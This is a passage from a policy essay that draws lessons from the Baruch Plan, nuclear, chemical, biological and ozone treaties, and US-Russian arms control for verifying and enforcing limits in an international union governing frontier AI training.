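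The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The consultants wanted the system to give other nations enough warning to act, alone or together, but they did not plan how to punish a violator. This would have been a confederacy without its own army, but not a weak one, because its common body would have run a whole industry.

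Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan relied on "denaturing", a way of mixing reactor fuel so that it would be hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work. The plan also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, as Acheson's committee said expressly when it passed the plan on.

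### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch did not want merely to present other people's ideas, so he changed the plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, made a survey of the world's uranium one of the first steps, and added punishment for violations.

In his speech of 14 June, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the proposed Atomic Development Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought the UN could not spend that time debating. He therefore wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority, and wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in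 such cases.

Critics thought the veto was the wrong thing for Bernard Baruch to fight over. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that once a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, whether or not anyone had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. That is true of a Soviet violation, which the others could have stopped only by fighting. But without a veto, the Security Council could have acted lawfully against a smaller country protected by a permanent member.

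Wallace's other criticism was more damaging. The Soviet Union's two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the plan asked it to give up both at the start. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan, keeping the information and their bombs. Soviet officials also feared that a map of their mines and laboratories would serve as a target list.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone had built a system to check on the others.

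### Why Washington and Moscow held back

Craig thinks neither government was seriously trying by then. In his account, the discovery of Soviet atomic spies had already turned the White House against sharing control, and Truman sent Baruch to the UN so that Moscow would take the blame. Craig also says Baruch refused to hand over any material or information until inspection was complete, but in his speech Baruch offered some information during the talks and more once the Authority existed, and he promised to give up national control in stages. The United States would still have stopped making bombs only after the whole system was working.

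*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines the Soviet side using Stalin's papers. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Even so, he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked hard on a counter-proposal. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In Holloway's reading, Stalin needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to deny the Americans any political gain from their nuclear monopoly. Holloway does not take the proposal as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal.

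Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Many also expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union had too little good uranium. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their country's survival.

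In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

The failure had so many causes that it is weak evidence for Craig's case for a world state. According to Holloway, Stalin was building his bomb regardless of what guarantees the Americans offered, so nobody found out what a better guarantee would have achieved. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional arms. The two countries became roughly equal in nuclear arms around 1970 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972.

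### Inspecting what nations own: the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN disbanded its atomic commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded a much weaker body, the IAEA. Countries own their nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts the material, which is roughly the arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had said would not be enough. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an account by the blogger Signore Galilei, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

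The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise that the five will work towards disarmament. If the IAEA's board finds a member in breach, it reports the case to the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto.

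In **Iraq**, inspectors failed to detect a secret uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre in the 1980s and accounted for all the fuel Iraq had declared, while Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium, some of them at the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council allowed inspectors to go anywhere. That June a team photographed trucks carrying away huge magnetic enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The United States had used such machines in the Second World War and then given them up as wasteful. So hardly anyone was looking for them, which was almost exactly the kind of mistake the consultants of 1946 had foreseen.

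Acting on the discovery was easier, because Iraq had been defeated and the great powers agreed. The IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme over the next few years. In 1997 it adopted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and take environmental samples. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

Iraq also shows that good inspection does not always restrain the accusing state. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded about two weeks later and found no evidence of one either.

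International control failed in **North Korea** mostly for lack of action. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

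The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor but feared a war that could devastate Seoul. In 1994 it negotiated a freeze instead, promising fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The plutonium plants stayed shut for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period from its first announcement. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month, and the Council took no measures.

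North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, fourteen years after inspectors had caught North Korea making a false declaration about its nuclear material. China has never wanted to press North Korea to the point of collapse, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Efforts to control **Iran's** nuclear program have had both problems at different times. Iran worked on uranium enrichment in secret from the 1980s until 2002, when an exile group revealed the plant at Natanz. Inspectors saw a good deal after that. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, and in 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to cap its enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce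 enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

The 2015 deal addressed Baruch's problem with the veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them.

The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors measured the stock as it grew. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three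 nuclear sites on 22 June.

Britain, France and Germany then used the reversed veto, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran had meanwhile restricted the inspectors, who could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. Military action had destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but the latest fighting made the missing uranium, which mattered most, even harder to trace.

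| | Did inspectors find the violation in time? | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Disarmed it after a war over something else |
| Iraq in 2003 | There was none, and they reported no evidence of one | The United States invaded anyway |
| North Korea | Yes for plutonium, in 1992 | Bought a freeze, then imposed sanctions after the test |
| Iran before 2002 | No | Sanctions from 2006, then a deal |
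| Iran after 2018 | Yes, until they lost access | Sanctions and two rounds of bombing |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. Inspections explain only part of this. Germany and Japan, for example, had less need for their own nuclear weapons because the United States protected them. The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

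### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a class of weapons for all members, including the great powers. Eight members declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors watched the destruction of these stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

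The strongest armies lost relatively little by giving up chemical weapons, because gas is unreliable in battle and works badly against soldiers with masks and suits. It is still useful against civilians, and Syria's government used it against them. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after the United States threatened air strikes and Russia, Syria's ally, brokered the terms. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

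Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. When investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate blamed the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The convention's members voted in 2018, over Russian opposition, to let the inspectorate itself identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made the government disarm. After rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back, and officials now think more than a hundred sites may need inspection.

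No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool, even in Syria's case. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence, may find nothing because the host has cleaned up the site, and invites a request in return. An AI union could include the same right in its treaty and find that no member dared to use it. Routine surprise inspections, perhaps assigned by lot, would be safer because they would not imply an accusation.

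The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, judging that the weapons were of little extra use to a country with nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

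In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the United States had no right to inspect the plant, and a formal complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Proof came only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992.

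Outside suspicion of a huge violation therefore produced no result for more than a decade. A state can also use the complaint procedure for its own ends, as Russia did in 2022 when it alleged that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council. With no inspectorate to examine either claim, governments mostly believed whichever side they already trusted.

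### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements dealt with a technology that had no military importance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were destroying the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

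It helped the Montreal Protocol that the largest producer of CFCs, the American company DuPont, thought it could make substitutes and wanted its competitors to face the same limits. The US government also expected the agreement to prevent so many skin cancers that this benefit alone would justify the cost to Americans. To persuade other countries to join, members agreed not to buy CFCs, or certain products containing them, from countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund to pay for new equipment. China and India joined only after richer countries had promised the money.

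The same approach worked on members that fell short. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia was poor and had little reason to defend an outdated industry, so we can infer little from this case about how it would have responded to a limit on its missiles.

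In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012 because someone was making it again. Campaigners posing as buyers found foam makers in China who admitted using it. The next year another team used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

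The scientists did not need China's permission to detect the gas, because it drifted to them. Even so, the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone published the evidence. China's leaders had little to gain by protecting small firms that were also breaking Chinese law, and they could comply without weakening the country. A government that had ordered the violation itself might have responded very differently.

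### American and Russian limits, and where they ended

The two largest nuclear powers made their deepest cuts without a substantial joint institution. They monitored each other by satellite, and each promised not to obstruct the other's satellites. They also exchanged lists of their weapons and, from 1988, inspected each other's bases. Under one treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. Together they had more than 60,000 warheads in 1986 and have fewer than 11,000 now, though much of the reduction went beyond what any treaty required.

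Deudney dates the unravelling of arms control to about the turn of the century. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, tried unsuccessfully for five years to persuade Russia to change course, and then left that treaty as well. Here too the problem was enforcement rather than detection. Once Russia had denied the charge, the only strong remedy the United States had was to stop complying itself, which freed Russia from the limit.

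New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numbers for another year. President Trump called it a good idea, but the two governments never formally agreed to it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Trump called for a new and better treaty. China, whose smaller arsenal is growing quickly, has refused to join such talks, and many in Washington no longer want limits that leave China out.

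### What the successes had in common, and where AI falls

| | Where it helped | Where it was missing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | New coolants for CFCs; American protection for Germany and Japan | North Korea's bomb | Partial |
| Visibility | CFCs in the air; missile silos | Iraq's hidden plants; Soviet germ weapons | Good for large data centres, poor for what they compute |
| Low military value | CFCs; gas, for strong armies | Nuclear weapons | Missing |
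| Side payments | The Montreal fund | The 1946 plans | Useful for most states, but not for the two that matter most |
| Great-power agreement | The NPT; the Montreal Protocol | 1946; Syria after 2013 | Talks, but no limits |

Smaller, more specialised AI models can replace a frontier model for many jobs, such as reading medical scans, but they won't satisfy a government or company that wants to be ahead of everyone else. A country that only wants protection is easier to satisfy. Germany could do without a nuclear bomb while it trusted American nuclear protection, and a middle-sized state might likewise accept a bargain like the one Forethought would offer outsiders. The state would need more than a promise, though, because its supplier could cut it off.

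AI is easier to detect than germ weapons but harder to detect than missiles. Satellites can find large data centres much as they found missile silos. But a forbidden training run gives off nothing like CFC-11, which a neighbouring country could measure from its own territory, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to verify than nuclear technology. The nuclear cases also suggest that better sensors would solve only part of the problem, since North Korea still got the bomb after inspectors caught it early.

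AI's military value is the worst sign for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the value of nuclear weapons plateaus. Once a state can survive an attack and strike back, more warheads add little, so its leaders can accept a limit. They saw no such plateau for AI. If each improvement keeps bringing a military advantage, some state will see any limit as a permanent defeat. Governments might be more willing to accept a limit if they came to see systems above some level as too unreliable to use, which is part of why armies gave up poison gas.

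Offers of money and technology could persuade most countries to join an AI agreement, as they did with the ozone treaty, but could not persuade the two that already have frontier AI. Each of those two would gain most from the other's restraint, which a fund cannot buy.

Agreement between the great powers comes closest to being a condition for everything else. In every success above, they either wanted the same result or cared too little to stop it, and the violations that went unpunished usually had a great power behind them. Seven or eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and the factors overlap, since great powers agree more readily about things of little military use. A deal on AI has one advantage over a deal on the atom in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly and the Soviet Union had little to trade, because Washington and Beijing each have something to give up. But the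 Soviet Union accepted limits only after it had caught up. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, they will not sign a freeze while it would keep them in second place, which is when American leaders may be most willing to offer one.

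## Punishing violations and responding to withdrawal

Suppose the United States and China signed a limit on frontier training, and inspectors later found that one of them had broken it. The other members would have to judge whether the breach was a mistake or an attempt to take the lead, and then decide what penalty they could impose. A member could also avoid a breach by lawfully leaving the union before exceeding the limit.

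### Whether treaties need punishment

Most treaties have weak penalties or none, yet governments appear to keep most of their promises. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that this is because governments negotiate terms that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules partly from habit, since they don't have time to reconsider every obligation. When a state does fall short, they argue, the usual reasons are that the text is unclear, the state lacks the money or staff to comply, or the change takes longer than the drafters expected. They therefore favour clarifying the rule, helping the state comply or allowing more time. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

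They admit that this is a starting assumption and that no statistics could prove it. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey against its invasion of Kuwait. But they have a good example in the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials claimed that it tracked objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty, raised the matter for years and made progress on other arms agreements depend on resolving it. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

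Washington could be patient because one radar did not upset the main bargain, under which neither side would deploy a national missile defence. Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to traffic police ignoring drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. They expect states to be stricter where security is at stake, and they think a flagrant breach by a major power could make a whole treaty collapse. States would have little room to tolerate violations of an AI limit if a single hidden training run could produce a dangerous model.

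In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that governments mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a demanding agreement would fare. They compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent and finds that its orchestras still make few mistakes. A board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestras have switched to easier music. They call an agreement "deep" if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise do, and they expect deeper agreements to need stronger punishment.

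The American-Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s fit this account, because their limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the first Montreal Protocol largely required cuts that producers of ozone-destroying gases would have made voluntarily. As world trade rules became more demanding, governments also strengthened enforcement. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it.

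Some of their evidence is less convincing. They concede that the treaties eliminating whole classes of missiles at the end of the Cold War were deep and had little enforcement, though they suspect that the Soviet collapse explains this. As an example of cheating, they cite two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, built under a naval treaty of the 1920s that capped them at 33,000. But American officials could point to a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection, which is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes have in mind. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20 per cent heavier than Japan's government had announced, is a better example.

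A limit on frontier AI would be deep, since it would stop companies and governments from doing what they are now spending heavily to do. But many breaches would be innocent. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a poor country might miss the deadline for declaring its small clusters because it doesn't know where to look for them. It would need engineers, and a fine would only make it hide the problem. A secret site with 100,000 chips would be deliberate, but a government that cheats will claim confusion, as Soviet officials did. The union would therefore have to offer help with a deadline and treat silence after that date as a refusal.

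### When cheating pays

A simple model gives some idea of how much detection and punishment the union would need. Let G be what a member gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and let p be the chance that inspectors catch it. If they catch it, it gains nothing, and with probability q the other members make it bear a cost S. The member does better to comply if

p × q × S > (1 − p) × G,

which is the same as p > G / (G + q × S).

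Suppose a cheater gains 100 if undetected and loses 10 if punished. If half of all discoveries lead to punishment, inspectors must catch more than 95 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. If only one discovery in ten leads to punishment, as might happen with a great power, they must catch more than 99 per cent.

| Cost of the punishment (gain from cheating = 100) | Detection needed if punishment follows half the time | Detection needed if it follows one time in ten |
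|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 67% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. But they show that a small penalty hardly helps, even when it is certain to be imposed on those caught. With a penalty of 10, inspectors would still have to catch 91 per cent of cheats. Current inspection methods can't catch that share at small or hidden sites.

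The model treats a government as a single person who weighs average outcomes, knows the odds and decides once. It also assumes that trying to cheat costs nothing. If a secret data centre cost 10, a detection rate above 90 per cent would deter cheating without any punishment. Inspection can therefore deter by itself, as Chayes and Chayes maintain, but only if it is very good or the secret project is very expensive.

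The riskiest assumption is that inspectors arrive before a government finishes training its model. If they arrive later, the government may keep the weights even after it is caught. Suppose its full gain from cheating is 100. If it keeps even a tenth of that, it gains 10, while a punishment of 10 imposed half the time takes away only 5 on average. The government would then benefit from cheating even if inspectors caught every violation. For an AI union, an alarm in the first week of a training run could be more useful than a heavier penalty afterwards.

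In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether a government that understood superintelligence would want to cheat. They argue that a race to build it would risk a war between great powers, the loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected its rival to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

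They illustrate the idea with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident, and if it were more than 10, the state should race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

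Leaders in Washington and Beijing would probably not agree that a lone winner gets so little. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will race. A trust dilemma can turn into a race even when neither government is greedy, simply because each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's restraint.

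### When one side could win for good

Governments deal with one another year after year, which makes punishment easier. A country that cheats on a trade deal this year can expect higher tariffs next year. Downs and colleagues work through an example in which two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Each side would have to threaten two periods of retaliation to protect an agreement that cut tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require the threat of longer retaliation. Even the threat of a permanent tariff war could not protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

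The punishment in such a case must take away at least as much as the cheat gained. It does not have to equal the harm to the victim or be fair. Suppose a country gets 3 a year while both sides comply, 5 in the year it cheats, and 1 a year after the agreement breaks down. By cheating, it gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. A government that values each year at least half as much as the year before will therefore comply.

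That reasoning fails if a country that cheats can win so completely that nobody can punish it. Suppose cheating has some chance of making a country permanently dominant, worth 5 every year, and otherwise leads to the usual breakdown. A very patient government will cheat if the chance of winning is above one half. If dominance is worth 20 a year, it will cheat if the chance is above about 11 per cent. Patience normally protects agreements, but it doesn't help here because the gains from dominance last as long as the punishment would have.

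Whether AI could give anyone such a victory depends largely on nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that a country that lost the AI race could still destroy the winner, unless the winner's AI could disable the loser's arsenal. They are unsure whether it could. Warheads are old technology that nobody can hack from outside, and sea water limits how far away any sensor can detect a submarine's noise. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is more confident that arsenals would survive. He argues that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons.

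If they are right, losing the AI race would cost a nuclear power much of its influence abroad but leave it able to defend its own territory. It could still retaliate, so the repeated game would go on. But leaders may still fear a disarming strike, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that this fear alone could provoke an attack. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to give more people authority to launch, or to build systems that fire automatically, and either step would make an accidental war more likely.

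An AI union would be harder to combine with Deudney's nuclear one because the order of steps matters. Ready nuclear weapons that can survive an attack would stop the winner of an AI race from permanently overpowering the others. If members dismantled those weapons first, under Deudney's plan, they would have more to gain by cheating on the AI limit. The AI limit would have to come first, or the fortified sites where members could rebuild weapons would have to be safe from the best AI that anyone might secretly have.

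### Shutting a violator out

Most international bodies that enforce rules do so by exclusion. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the term "outcasting" for denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership, without force. They trace the practice through medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police, and through church law, which relied on excommunication. Their main modern case is the World Trade Organization, which rules on a dispute and limits the retaliation, but leaves the punishment to the injured country, which raises its own trade barriers (summarised in Opinio Juris' *Outcasting*, 2011). A common body with no soldiers could work in the same way.

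An AI union would have to choose carefully what to exclude violators from. In trade, a country can answer a tariff with a tariff. But if members answered a forbidden training run with forbidden runs of their own, they would add to the danger. The same problem arises in environmental treaties, because nobody can withhold a healthy ozone layer from one country. Hathaway and Shapiro find that the solution there is to withhold something else. An AI union could withhold chips, trade or access to the best permitted models.

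Excluding a violator also harms the members who impose the exclusion, so each will hope that the others do it, and the union would need to make it compulsory. Members can also be too eager to exclude a rival. American AI companies would profit from shutting out Chinese ones, and vice versa, so a neutral court should confirm the breach and keep the penalty proportionate. When time is short, careful review could delay the compulsory penalty too long, since the court may still be hearing evidence when the forbidden model is finished.

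Outcasting also favours the strong, a weakness no procedure can cure. Antigua and Barbuda, which had a large online gambling industry, won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on it. In 2007 arbitrators let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year. But a country of fewer than 100,000 people could hardly hurt the United States by taxing American goods, and the tax would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. Years later, the United States had still not changed its law to comply. Barbados would be in the same position if it won a judgment against an American laboratory, unless larger members had to join in the punishment.

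Opinio Juris also presents the argument that international law can take away only the benefits it created, so a state that refuses to join out of fear for its sovereignty is only a voluntary outcast. This is reassuring for a small state worried about domination, but less so for everyone else if the state that refuses is the United States or China, since either might do well without joining.

### Chips, markets and certificates

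Advanced chips seem to be the best thing to withhold, but the threat works only on a member that would otherwise get them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so China would have little access to lose if it broke a limit. The union would first have to supply China with chips on normal terms, and Americans who oppose trading chips for safety promises would fight that. A long embargo also gives its target a reason to build its own chip factories, which would eventually make the threat ineffective.

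An embargo can also work too slowly. It stops future deliveries, but a country with 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run with the chips it has. The embargo would hurt more over several years, as those chips wear out and become outdated. It might therefore restrain a member that expects to need many generations of chips, but it would do little to stop one that thinks a single run could be decisive.

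In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could also cut off the United States. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Netherlands on its alliance with the United States, so q, the chance that either would carry out such a threat, is low.

General trade gives the two great powers more leverage over each other. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Within about three weeks the two governments agreed to suspend the main measures for a year. Each had shown it could hurt the other quickly, but neither wanted to continue for long. A violator that expected trade penalties to be suspended as quickly might wait them out.

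*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more orderly way to enforce standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking whether their regulators enforced agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. A country might have to apply both rules to keep its own certificate. The plan borrows from civil aviation, where international auditors check each country's aviation authority and leave it to supervise its airlines.

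This design suits a weak confederacy because the organisation needs few inspectors and no power over companies, and a government has a commercial reason to keep its regulators honest. It would probably work well on middle-sized exporting countries. But as AI spreads through design, accounting and programming, almost every product will have some AI in its supply chain. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to either ban most American goods or find an excuse not to. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project to a military base without risking its certificate.

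Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, focus mainly on military systems. They think conventional arms control cannot work for AI, because civilian and military systems are too alike and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and to avoid losing valuable markets. Exclusion might well discipline a company, or a newcomer that wanted to sell to the cartel's members, but it would not discipline the founders, because they would control the markets.

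### Courts that reach companies and persons

Hamilton's solution to disobedient states was to bind individuals instead. Much AI development takes place in companies that courts can reach, so the members of a union could promise to make unlicensed frontier training a crime, hold executives personally liable, and let competitors or citizens sue when a regulator fails to act. Executives who might go to prison will probably take more care than a government that might face sanctions, so both p and q could be fairly high for private breaches.

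The arrangement depends on governments wanting their courts to act. If a government had ordered the forbidden run, or had quietly approved it, its prosecutors would not pursue the case. Judges in other countries could still seize the company's foreign assets or arrest its staff when they travelled, but those countries would risk retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them for more than 1,000 days and released them just as Meng was allowed to go home.

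The United States has also acted to protect its own citizens. It imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in 2020, after the court opened an investigation that could have covered American soldiers in Afghanistan, and did so again in 2025. Judges of an AI court would have to expect the same if the court charged people in a secret American or Chinese project. The union could at least share the risk, for example by treating a reprisal against one member's judges as a breach that all the others must answer. That would give a small country some reason to expect their support.

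### Sabotage and war

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would tolerate a rival's attempt to gain a lasting lead through AI, and that data centres are easy to disrupt. States would therefore deter one another by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could escalate to overt attacks on power plants and data centres.

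MAIM would need no treaty or common body, which appeals to people who doubt that treaties work. It would also leave punishment to the only states strong enough to inflict it. In theory, it also solves the problem of late punishment, since sabotage aims to stop the training run rather than punish the culprit afterwards.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, though. Everyone would know if a city had been destroyed, and a missile's path would show who had fired it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot see a rival's progress in AI as clearly. They could miss an advance that comes from better methods, or attack a project that was no threat. Mueller points to the opposite problem in Kreps and colleagues. A victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or a killing, in which case it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate.

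A deterrent also has to be visible, but sabotage works best in secret. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 before outsiders understood what it was. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. The owner of a damaged data centre might recover even faster if it had stored copies of the model weights elsewhere, as any careful owner would.

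A multi-sovereign variant of MAIM would build sabotage into an international organisation that held most of the world's frontier computing in a few sites far from cities. The organisation could cut a violator's access to models and chips in stages. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut a site down by remote control, and states with the means could bomb it as a last resort. The same checks would apply to the organisation itself, in case someone captured it.

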